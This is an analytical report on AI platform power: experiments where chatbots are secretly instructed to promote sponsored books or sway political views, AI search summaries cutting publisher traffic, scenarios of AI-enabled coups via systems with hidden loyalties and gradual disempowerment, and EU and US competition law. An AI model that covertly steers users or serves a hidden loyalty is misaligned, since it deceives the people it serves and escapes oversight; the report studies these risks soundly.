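| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

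The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted, and participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. If participants had chosen at random, 20 per cent would have picked a sponsored book, so putting these books first had little effect. The instruction to persuade accounted for most of the difference, and it worked about equally well with all five models.

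The warning and labels reduced the effect by less than six points, a difference that was not statistically significant. One reason may be that readers can't tell from a label on a sponsored book that the chatbot has undersold the others. The models praised sponsored books, but their success was more closely associated with describing the other books flatly or raising doubts about them.

However, the participants were not spending their own money, and people probably take more care over a $2,000 holiday than over a free book. The steering also did not obviously leave them worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered $1 for the book, about as many people kept it in the persuasion groups as in the search group. But real advertising could be more effective than this experiment suggests, because advertisers would match products to customers instead of choosing them at random.

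Users can resist some steering with a short prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested a counter-prompt of about 30 tokens, or some twenty words, on 12 models. The prompt removed the tendency to recommend sponsored products from all of them, though according to the paper it is unlikely to help with harmful products. A standing instruction might do the same for an agent that buys things by itself, but few people are likely to write one.

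AI companies have taken different positions on advertising, according to the French authority's account as summarised by PPC Land, a marketing news site. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026, for users of its free and low-cost Go plans. Perplexity abandoned its tests early that year because it feared losing users' trust. In February Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertising.

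An advertisement separate from the answer resembles the placement in the book experiment, which hardly changed what people chose. The danger begins when payment changes the answer itself. Even if advertising were banned, a provider that takes a cut of each sale would still be tempted to change its answers. These experiments show what steering could achieve, but none of them examined the instructions that companies give their agents, so they don't show that any provider is steering people.

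Sellers can influence shopping agents without paying the agents' makers. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent. On average, this raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the most successful added more than 23 points. An agent's maker may therefore have less control over its recommendations than its critics and advertisers assume.

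### Summaries that replace the page

An AI company can affect whether people looking for information open a website at all. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured this for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google often puts above its search results. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. It left Google unchanged for the first group. For the second, it removed the summaries and moved the other results up. It sent the third to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but many in that group dropped out or got round the extension, so their results are only suggestive.

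On searches that triggered a summary, participants who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, 38 per cent fewer than the 0.61 made by those who didn't see it. In a revised version of the paper from June 2026, the fall is 39.8 per cent, and searches without any click rose by 34.5 per cent, PPC Land reports. About 42 per cent of searches triggered a summary. If the other searches normally lead to as many clicks per search, websites lost about 17 per cent of their clicks from Google overall (0.42 × 39.8).

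Participants who lost Google's summaries were as satisfied with their searches as those who kept them, and found information just as easily. Clicks on advertisements did not change either, so Google kept that traffic while other websites lost traffic. This outcome suits Google, but Google could have introduced the summaries because it feared losing users to ChatGPT, and the experiment did not examine its reasons. The experiment covered only people who used Chrome on a desktop computer, with Google as their main search engine.

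AI summaries link to their sources, but few people follow the links. In the experiment, these links accounted for about 8 per cent of all clicks.

Publishers usually earn less when fewer people visit their pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that just over half of the 61,212 pages cited by Google's AI summaries had visible advertisements, which earn money only when somebody opens the page. Publishers also lose the chance to turn occasional readers into subscribers.

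Some publishers have lost a great deal of traffic, though not all of it to AI. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21 per cent of its staff. But Google introduced AI Overviews only in 2024, so something else must have caused part of the decline. Small publishers lost an average of 60 per cent of their search traffic over two years, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat that PPC Land cites. Nobody has yet run an experiment that measures publishers' loss of income.

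A publisher can't easily protect its traffic by withholding its articles, because Google can still summarise other sources and readers will still have less reason to click. Agarwal and Sen think licence fees could replace some of the lost advertising income, but that small publishers lack the bargaining power that may let large ones negotiate them. If many good publishers withheld their work or went out of business, the summaries would probably get worse.

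AI summaries don't necessarily narrow what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a randomised trial with 37,561 readers who used the Washington Post's search page in autumn 2024. About 11,000 of them saw an AI answer that cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. The paper concludes that AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse. A newspaper has good reason to design answers that lead people to its articles. Google has less reason to, because clicks on its ads held up even when people stayed on the results page.

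### Political persuasion

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode showed that one change to a chatbot can reach all its users at once, but this one was so crude that people noticed immediately. A company trying to influence politics would presumably be more subtle.

Chatbots can change minds when people agree to discuss politics with them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with a model moved British adults' opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. In one of its studies, 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues,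 2026) found sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions. But in studies like these, the researchers choose the topic and keep the conversation on it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features, and gave 3,160 registered American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

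Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

The hidden version had few openings to bring up basic income, and mentioned it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four in ten participants never came across the subject, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Among participants who did, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Both models were able to persuade people, moving opinions by more than half a standard deviation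 in a separate test with direct conversations.

Steering worked much better in the bookshop partly because shoppers ask for recommendations, which lets the chatbot promote something every time, whereas people rarely ask how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Nearly 6 per cent of the conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation.

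A determined company might shift opinions more than this experiment did, by training a model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions, or by slanting its answers on many subjects at once. An agent that prepares a daily news briefing could influence its reader every morning, and leaving out a story is harder to spot than inserting an argument. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be fairly easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. They also point out that outsiders could detect a slant by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

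### Would users leave?

The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about how well steering would work over several years in a market with rivals. Salvi and colleagues studied a single shopping session, and Velez and colleagues paid their participants to keep using the chatbot. Participants whose chatbot had hidden instructions found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it after the study, but nobody observed whether they switched to another chatbot.

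Steering is profitable only if few enough users notice it and leave. Suppose a provider has 100 users, earns $10 a month from each, and can earn $2 more from each by steering them. In the book experiment, about 22 per cent of participants noticed some bias when the chatbot openly promoted books. If the same share of the provider's users noticed and all of them left, the remaining 78 would bring in $936 a month, less than the original $1,000. If only half of those who noticed left, the remaining 89 would bring in $1,068. Agents are harder to leave than chatbots, so competition gives their users less protection from steering.

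Perplexity's retreat from advertising suggests that companies worry about losing trust, at least while users can leave easily. But accidental biases create no scandal, and a user who never sees the hotel her agent passed over has no reason to complain. If rival models share the bias, she could switch providers and still miss the same hotel.

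## Could control of AI platforms become control of the economy and politics?

An agent that steers its user to the wrong hotel does limited harm. Some researchers, and the head of at least one AI company, worry about something much larger: whoever controls the most capable AI could come to control most of the economy, and then the government too. The argument comes in several versions, but most of them follow roughly these steps:

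1. AI agents take over much of the work that people now do for pay.
2. A few companies control those agents.
3. The companies keep their lead for years.
4. Their control of the economy turns into control of politics.
5. Courts, voters, rival companies and other states fail to stop them.

The first step has begun in programming but is still a forecast for most other work. Only the second describes the world today, and whether it does depends on what "control" means. Researchers dispute the third and fourth, and the fifth is a guess about how people would respond to a situation they have never faced.

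An argument with this many steps is easy to overrate. If each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the chance of all five is only about 17 per cent. At 50 per cent per step, it is about 3 per cent. But some versions don't need every step, so the chance that at least one comes true is higher than the chance of the full sequence.

### Versions of the argument

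Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, gives the broadest account in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She describes three ways a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future. They could use AI to seize control of a government or another institution, they could become so rich that institutions no longer constrain them, or the public could lose its ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. She worries most about combinations of these, because money buys influence over information, and a confused public is easier to disempower.

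Others have developed parts of this. Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden wrote a paper on AI-enabled coups. "The intelligence curse", by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, describes how governments that depend on taxes from AI companies have less reason to serve their citizens. Jan Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over economic and cultural roles. In that scenario, power may pass to the AI systems themselves.

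Two versions of this argument start from markets. Korinek and Vipra's intelligence feedback loop could put one company far ahead in selling a product that, if AI became fully general, could do almost any office job. The scenario in the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) requires much less capable AI. Colville, who worked on it, warns of political coercion, which could happen once people depend on one agent for everything from shopping to government services.

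| Version | Who gains power | Must someone intend it? | Must one company be far ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Vipra | One AI company, or a few | No | Yes, for a monopoly |
| Open Markets Institute | Owners of a few agents, or states that influence them | Yes, for coercion | No |
| AI-enabled coups | A head of state, an official or a company's leader | Yes | Only in some scenarios |
| Intelligence curse | AI companies and the governments they fund | No | No |
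| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly AI systems themselves | No | No |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, combines several of these concerns in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He warns of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and notes that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeds John D. Rockefeller's at its height (Fortune, 2026). In a podcast interview the next month, he said he was uneasy about how much power AI companies had gained "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's company sells AI, so he has an interest in people believing it is immensely powerful, but warning that AI companies may become too powerful also invites regulation of Anthropic.

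### How much work will agents do?

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies and that teams of a few people have built businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. These are early signs of the first step. Outside software, agents still handle a small share of economic activity, even in online shopping.

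In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. "Disrupt" is vague, since a job can change a great deal without disappearing. Hadshar cites a survey in which researchers who had published in leading AI journals collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead when all occupations would be fully automated, they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. A job is a collection of tasks, so the two answers should be closer than 69 years apart. The researchers may expect society to adopt AI very slowly, or they may have no settled view.

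Economists' standard reason to doubt that workers would become worthless is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, its lead is larger in some tasks than in others, so people can still earn money by doing the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Amodei replies, in an extract that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that this logic breaks down when AI is thousands of times more productive. Suppose an agent can do a clerk's daily work for 5 cents of computing power. Even if the clerk has a comparative advantage in that work, no employer would pay him more than 5 cents a day for it, which is too little to live on and less than it would cost to supervise him.

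The need for human physical work could delay this outcome for a long time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar accepted that human labour might become more valuable before it becomes less so, as agents take over desk jobs and the remaining manual tasks limit how fast everything else can proceed. Electricians and nurses would then have more bargaining power than they do now. Voters could use that period to strengthen the institutions they would later depend on, but they would have to see the need while wages were still rising.

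### How large could one company become?

Hadshar points out that no company today has revenue as high as 1 per cent of world output. Walmart has the most, at $680 billion, which is about 0.6 per cent of the world's $110 trillion output. AI companies have much less. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic was taking in more than $65 billion a year by August 2026, or about 0.06 per cent of world output.

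If revenue R doubles every year, the number of doublings needed to reach a target T is

n = log₂(T/R).

One per cent of world output is $1.1 trillion, about 17 times Anthropic's revenue, which would have to double 4.1 times to reach it. Reaching 10 per cent, or $11 trillion, would take 7.4 doublings. If Anthropic's revenue kept doubling every year, it would pass 1 per cent of current world output in the autumn of 2030 and 10 per cent in early 2034. World output would also grow in the meantime. If it grew 5 per cent a year, Anthropic would take 4.4 years to reach 1 per cent and 8.0 years to reach 10 per cent.

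However, revenue overstates a firm's share of output. World output includes only the value that each firm adds, which is its revenue minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a travel app, the app's maker pays an AI company $60 for its model, and the AI company pays a cloud company $40 for computing power. Together, the three firms have $200 in revenue but produce only $100 of output, of which the AI company adds $20. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so much of its revenue also goes to suppliers. Revenue overstates Walmart's share too, because Walmart spends most of its revenue on the goods it sells.

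The table shows the effect if an AI company added 40 cents of value for every dollar of revenue. This ratio is illustrative and is not an estimate of Anthropic's actual ratio.

| Share of world output | Doublings if all revenue counts as output | Doublings if 40 per cent counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 10 per cent | 7.4 | 8.7 |

Four or five doublings are conceivable, since Anthropic's revenue is already 4.4 doublings above that of the whole generative AI market in 2023. But a company with almost no customers can double its revenue by finding a few more. Reaching $1.1 trillion would require selling more than any company ever has, and renting or building enough data centres to serve the customers.

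Competition makes it especially hard for one company to reach 10 per cent of world output. Roughly half of world output, about $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and Hadshar suggests that a similar share might eventually go to AI. AI companies would then have to charge about as much as the workers they replace. If competition kept the price of AI work at a fifth of the human wage, replacing every paid worker would bring in $10 trillion a year. Even if one company received all of that, it would have less than 10 per cent of today's output, and its customers would keep the other $40 trillion. People would buy more work at the lower price, which would raise the total, but several companies would probably share it.

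Falling prices are therefore a strong objection to the idea that an AI company will become richer than everyone else. They are a weaker objection to the first step, because a clerk replaced by an agent that does the work for 5 cents loses his wage whether or not the agent's maker profits. The people and firms that used to pay for such work gain the most, and many of them were already rich.

### Selling agents and commanding them

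Three companies supply most of the agents in use, but they don't direct the work those agents do. A bank that runs its customer service on Claude gives the instructions, much as a factory decides what to make with the electricity it buys. To control the bank, the supplier would have to cut it off, change what the agent does or use what it learns from the bank's data. Nobody has shown an AI company changing what agents do, or using what it learns from customers' data, to gain political influence. AI companies have cut off customers, including Windsurf, for commercial reasons.

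Sharp and colleagues suggest viewing agents as infrastructure that may govern access to essential goods and services. This view helps explain the Open Markets Institute's concern, because a city can't easily do without its water supplier even if the water is cheap. There are precedents in digital services. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that credit card processors decide in practice what sorts of goods people can sell online. Although processors earn only a small part of each sale, they have this power because sellers have few other ways to get paid.

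The same essay proposes, as a possible remedy, AI agents that act for individuals and counter the software companies already use against them, such as addictive feeds and pricing algorithms. Whether this works depends on whom the agents serve. Kapoor and colleagues expect the first successful agents to belong to platform companies and follow their business logic. They also see a major opportunity for newcomers to challenge today's giants, but add that this could simply put different companies at the top of the same platform economy.

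Open-weight models make it harder for an AI provider to cut off a customer, although a bank that has never tested a replacement may take a long time to switch. A threat to withdraw Claude is much less serious when the customer can use an open model four months behind than when it has no alternative. This protection could matter more than lower prices, but only as long as somebody keeps releasing open models.

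### Would a lead last?

Whether a lead lasts depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. If the speedup is only moderate, rivals can keep copying the leader. The near-tie between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in October 2026 fits a moderate speedup better than runaway progress. Hadshar also considers the possibility that progress will come less from expensive initial training and more from giving models extra computing time on each problem. More companies could then compete at the frontier. A financial crash could have the opposite effect. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms might absorb failing rivals.

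If research did speed up greatly, a short lag would matter much more. At the present pace, the length of task that models can handle takes more than 4.4 months to double, and 4.4 months is the lag that Mozilla estimated for open models. If task length doubled every 1.1 months, a company 4.4 months ahead would be four doublings ahead, and its models could handle tasks 16 times as long. The gap would be smaller if faster research also helped followers catch up sooner.

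An extreme outcome is "outgrowing the world", a term Hadshar takes from Davidson. Suppose a company produces 1 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. Its output relative to everyone else's would rise by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or 1.26, each year. It would produce half of world output after about 20 years and 99 per cent after 40. Hadshar lists reasons to doubt this would happen. To outgrow everyone else on its own, a company or country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to keep its own factions from trying to outgrow each other. Rivals now catch up with a new model within months, so an exclusive lead of 20 years would be unprecedented.

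Many versions of the argument don't require such a lead. Five companies with equally good models could together put millions of people out of work, and their executives would probably all want low taxes and light regulation. Competing firms already lobby together on these issues. But the five companies would also have reasons to expose one another's abuses, and a politician whom one company opposed could seek help from another. A small group of companies is therefore less dangerous than a single company, unless its members cooperate.

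### From wealth to political power

Rich people and large companies influence politics today, but even the richest can't dictate policy. For control of AI platforms to become control of politics, AI would have to strengthen that influence. The main way it might do so is by ending governments' and employers' need for most people. Amodei writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may fail if people lose that leverage. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, replies that people will lose it however wealth is distributed.

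This leverage depends on workers being hard to replace. Train drivers can disrupt a city by striking because nobody else can do their work at short notice, but a strike by people whom agents had already replaced would have no such effect. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that she expected some redistribution of AI's profits, at least within rich countries, but worried that people living on state payments would have no way to defend those payments. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that retired and unemployed people already vote and receive benefits without working. This is a good objection, and it suggests that people rely on values and laws for protection, as well as on bargaining power. But pensioners have working children, governments still depend on workers' taxes to pay pensions, and no democracy has had an electorate in which hardly anyone works.

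The intelligence curse is a hypothesis about AI based on the experience of oil states. Hadshar gives rough figures for the share of government revenue that comes from oil: about 30 per cent in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. One explanation is that Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil, which should reassure today's democracies. Another is that Norway never depended on oil to the same degree, in which case it is a poor guide to what would happen to a government that gets almost all its revenue from AI. With so few countries to compare, it is hard to know which explanation is right.

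Most governments are far from depending on AI companies for revenue in this way. Suppose a government collects 30 per cent of national income in tax, and taxes AI companies' profits at 25 per cent. For those taxes to supply 30 per cent of its revenue, as oil does in Norway, AI profits would have to equal 36 per cent of national income (0.30 × 0.30 / 0.25). For them to supply 70 per cent, as oil does in the Gulf states, profits would have to equal 84 per cent of national income. If the tax rate doubled, half the profits would be enough. Heavy taxes on AI would help to support people who lose their jobs, but would also make the government dependent on AI companies sooner. Anthropic's proposals include accounts that give every child a stake in capital from birth, according to The Decoder. Such accounts would depend less on each year's budget, though a later government could still tax or abolish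 them.

Hadshar imagines rich democracies that still hold elections, but in which parties use biased AI to choose candidates whom technology companies like, the candidates compete to offer the most generous payments, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment out of sight. The present evidence for this part of the argument is thin. Experiments show that chatbots can change opinions in a direct conversation, but eight weeks of covert persuasion had almost no effect. Hadshar's concern about narrower groups, such as judges and journalists who may need AI to keep up with the volume of information, is more plausible. A slanted summary that reaches a few hundred officials could matter more than one that reaches millions of voters, and fewer people could notice it.

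### Seizing a government

A coup does not require mass unemployment or control of the economy. Its organisers have always needed people to carry it out, and those people may refuse. Hadshar describes how AI could remove this obstacle if armed forces and ministries came to rely on AI systems that obeyed one person. A head of state might openly demand loyal systems, the head of a company might secretly have systems built to be loyal to him, or an attacker might break into someone else's systems.

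Such a group might not need to automate a whole army. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Small forces win when everyone else believes they have already won and does not resist, so control of information can matter more than the size of the force. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where few people would believe a general who announced that he was in charge.

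Armies usually buy new technology slowly, which gives testers time to check AI for hidden loyalties. Hadshar finds this only partly reassuring because an army that has delayed for years may rush when a rival moves first, before learning how to vet it. She points to the atomic bomb, which the United States built within about five years under the pressure of war. The technical danger is also uncertain, since researchers have trained models to pursue hidden objectives, but only simple ones that were easy to detect. If one company's models were far better than any others, a government might have nothing equally capable to test them with.

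A successful coup would put its leaders in charge of only one country. No government now makes all the important decisions in the world, and other states would have strong reasons to resist one that tried. Hadshar accepts that there could be a long path from seizing one institution to controlling the future. But a coup in one of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, would leave fewer states able to resist.

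### Who would stop it?

States can tax, regulate and take over companies, and AI companies respond to government orders, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models in June 2026. No AI company has police or an army. But law alone has not always been enough to restrain companies. Amodei mentions the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured the state or took on some of its functions, though the US government eventually broke up some of the largest Gilded Age monopolies.

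Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, has a reason to resist extreme concentration of power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar gave several reasons why resistance might still fail. Events could move too fast for courts and parliaments to respond. Secrecy could make it hard to tell an ordinary business deal from a permanent loss of power. Wars, unemployment or arguments over rights for AI could distract the public. And some of those who could resist might accept money instead.

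Suppose an investor has $2 million in shares, and an AI boom would raise their value to $10 million while slightly increasing the chance that her grandchildren live under an oligarchy. If she campaigns against the boom alone, she will almost certainly change nothing and may lose the $8 million gain. Ten thousand such investors might succeed together, but each would prefer that the others take the risk. Hadshar compares this to other policy questions on which elites fail to act in their own interest. The comparison is fair, but democracies have overcome this problem before without everyone's agreement, for instance by introducing antitrust laws and inheritance taxes.

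The fifth step therefore seems the most doubtful if the change takes decades. Voters would have time to notice job losses, newspapers to report them and parties to compete over how to respond. The step is more credible if most of the change happens within a couple of years, because the European Commission needed almost eight months just to issue its interim order on WhatsApp. The argument is strongest if rapid progress both creates the lead and leaves no time to respond to it, so doubting that AI can speed up its own development that much is a reason to doubt both the third and fifth steps.

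### When the state is the danger

Each power that lets a government restrain AI companies could also help it dominate its citizens. A government that took over the leading developers would have the best AI as well as an army, a police force and the power to tax. Amodei argues that current autocracies rely on people to carry out orders, and that people often refuse to be as cruel as their rulers want. AI systems would not limit rulers in this way unless someone had built them to obey the law instead of the ruler.

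Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger of this kind, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI. He ranks AI companies only fourth, which Mowshowitz calls "curious". The order is convenient for the head of an AI company, but it is defensible, since governments have carried out nearly all the mass repression in modern history and no AI company has yet used force against anyone. In his June essay, Amodei takes a more balanced view and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He wants judicial and legislative oversight of autonomous weapons, a ban on their use within the United States, and a right for anyone facing government action to use AI as good as the government's.

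Hadshar warns that closer oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. Officials and companies could also combine their power. She describes a fictional scenario in which a council of American officials and AI executives controls the country's AI development. When the president tries to block a merger between two AI companies, the council's economic models predict collapse and defeat by China, and the attempt fails. The models run on technology from one of the merging companies, and nobody else has AI good enough to check them.

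Competition among AI companies would help in that scenario, since a rival's model could be used to test the council's predictions. It would help less against a president who wanted AI systems loyal to himself. If one company refused to build them, he could go to another, and each company would know that refusing might only give a competitor the contract.

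## What can existing competition and platform law do?

Governments have three main legal tools against companies with too much market power. They can penalise a dominant company for abusing its position, stop a merger, or set rules in advance for gatekeepers. The European Commission has used its rules on abuse of dominance to open WhatsApp to rival assistants, and its gatekeeper rules to open Android. All three tools work less well against a new company whose own agent becomes the gatekeeper.

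### What an authority has to prove

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position. The Commission must define a market and show that the company dominates it. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50 per cent and have sometimes found it at about 40. The Commission must also show that the company's conduct could harm competition. The company can then argue that it had a good reason, such as security.

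Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, is narrower. The government has to prove that a company has monopoly power, which usually means a market share well above half, and that it gained or kept this power by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. US law also allows a monopolist to charge high prices, while EU law can treat an unfair price as an abuse. ChatGPT has 46.4 per cent of the users of AI assistants, which is just below the share at which EU law presumes dominance and probably well short of a monopoly under US law.

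Merger control applies before any harm occurs. Companies must notify authorities of large deals, and an authority can oppose a deal that would probably reduce competition substantially. The authority must therefore predict the deal's effects, although American agencies can rely on a presumption of harm to competition when a merger raises the concentration index enough.

The DMA requires the regulator to prove the least. The Commission has to show only that a company provides a service on the DMA's list and is big and established enough. ICLE points out that the Commission doesn't have to define a market, establish dominance or demonstrate harmful effects. Once designated a gatekeeper, the company has a fixed set of duties and can be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

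Competition law and the DMA can both apply to the same platform. WhatsApp is a gatekeeper service under the DMA, but the European Commission used Article 102 against Meta's ban on rival assistants. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first assessment of the DMA, cites that case as an example of using competition law against new practices.

### Markets without prices

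To define a market, authorities usually imagine that one company controls a whole group of products and ask whether it could profitably raise their price by about 5 per cent. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market must be wider. With a price rise t and a profit margin m, both as fractions of the price, the rise stops paying when the share of customers who leave exceeds

t/(t + m).

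Suppose an AI assistant costs $20 a month and its supplier keeps $12 of that, a margin of 60 per cent. A 5 per cent price rise is profitable unless more than 7.7 per cent of subscribers leave (0.05/(0.05 + 0.60)). If fewer would leave, AI assistants are a separate market.

Most people, however, pay nothing for their assistant. Even for Claude, only 13 per cent of users pay. A 5 per cent increase on a price of zero is still zero, so for users who don't pay, an authority has to ask how many would leave if the product got worse, for instance by showing more advertisements, and that is much harder to measure.

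Agents also compete with many different products and services. If the market included search engines, and these had four times as many users in total as AI assistants, ChatGPT's share would fall from 46.4 per cent to about 9 per cent. In hotel bookings, its share might be very small. A court could reasonably choose any of these markets, and its choice could decide the case.

Market share can understate a provider's power even when the market is clearly defined. When each shopper uses only one agent, a provider with 10 per cent of shoppers can charge shops a high fee to reach them. To bring an Article 102 case, the Commission would have to treat access to that agent's users as a separate market, in which the provider has a 100 per cent share. European telecoms regulators have defined markets this way for phone networks, because a call can reach a subscriber only through the subscriber's own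 network. Courts rarely accept such narrow markets elsewhere, and the argument would fail if many shoppers also used a second agent.

### Deals that are not quite mergers

Merger rules generally apply when one company buys another or its assets, so they may not cover a company that hires another's staff instead. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, without buying either company. Minority stakes raise a similar problem. ICLE cites a news report from April 2026 that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, one of its two closest rivals. The American, British and Brazilian authorities have looked into such partnerships or large technology companies' purchases of AI start-ups.

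Even if an authority could review these deals as mergers, it might still struggle. Suppose a company with 10 per cent of users buys a start-up with 0.5 per cent. The concentration index rises by 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 10 points, a tenth of the increase needed to trigger the American presumption. The main loss would be the competitor the start-up might have become, and nobody can prove what it would have become.

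Blocking partnerships could also do harm. Anthropic and OpenAI needed other companies' money and computing power to catch up with or overtake Google. A strict rule against large investors might have left the market with fewer independent developers of frontier models.

### How long cases take

The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. The appeals were still pending in December 2026. The table compares that case with four newer ones.

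| Action | Opened | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US case on Google search | October 2020 | Found illegal in August 2024; appeals pending | Over 6 years so far |
| US case on Google's advertising technology | January 2023 | Remedies in September 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
| EU interim order on WhatsApp | December 2025 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| EU order on Android under the DMA | January 2026 | July 2026 | 6 months |
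| EU designation of two cloud services under the DMA | November 2025 | December 2026 | 13 months |

The European Commission argues in its review that case-by-case competition law would have cost more and taken significantly longer than the DMA. The American cases support this. But the WhatsApp order, an interim order under competition law, took no longer than the Android order. Interim orders are quick because the Commission needs only a preliminary finding and an urgent risk of serious harm.

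The DMA works quickly mainly against companies already designated as gatekeepers. Google had been a gatekeeper for Android since 2023, so the Commission only had to specify what Google must do, though Google still has about a year to do most of it. Amazon and Microsoft were not yet gatekeepers for cloud services, so they don't have to comply until June 2027, almost 19 months after the Commission opened its investigations.

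### Would ChatGPT fall under the DMA?

The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests, which Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, sets out:

1. It has had an annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
2. Its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
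3. It has met those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A company that passes has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it.

OpenAI easily passes the first test, since investors value it at hundreds of billions of dollars. For the second, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT's search function alone, about 3.5 times the threshold. A search engine's business users are the firms whose websites it indexes, so ChatGPT's search function should also meet the 10,000 minimum.

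The third test is the most difficult because OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT only in autumn 2024, so the search function's first full year was 2025. If it had enough users that year and keeps them, OpenAI will complete three qualifying years at the end of 2027.

The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet these thresholds, after a market investigation into factors such as its size, its users' switching costs and its data advantages. It used this route for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, whose individual users are hard to count because most customers are businesses with company-wide contracts. Article 17(4) covers newcomers that are likely to become entrenched soon. Goehsl (2026), in *What if disruption really happens*, argues for applying it to successful challengers, because a newcomer and the incumbent it disrupts can both end up limiting competition.

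Whichever route the Commission takes, the service must be on the DMA's list. Three entries could fit ChatGPT or a personal agent.

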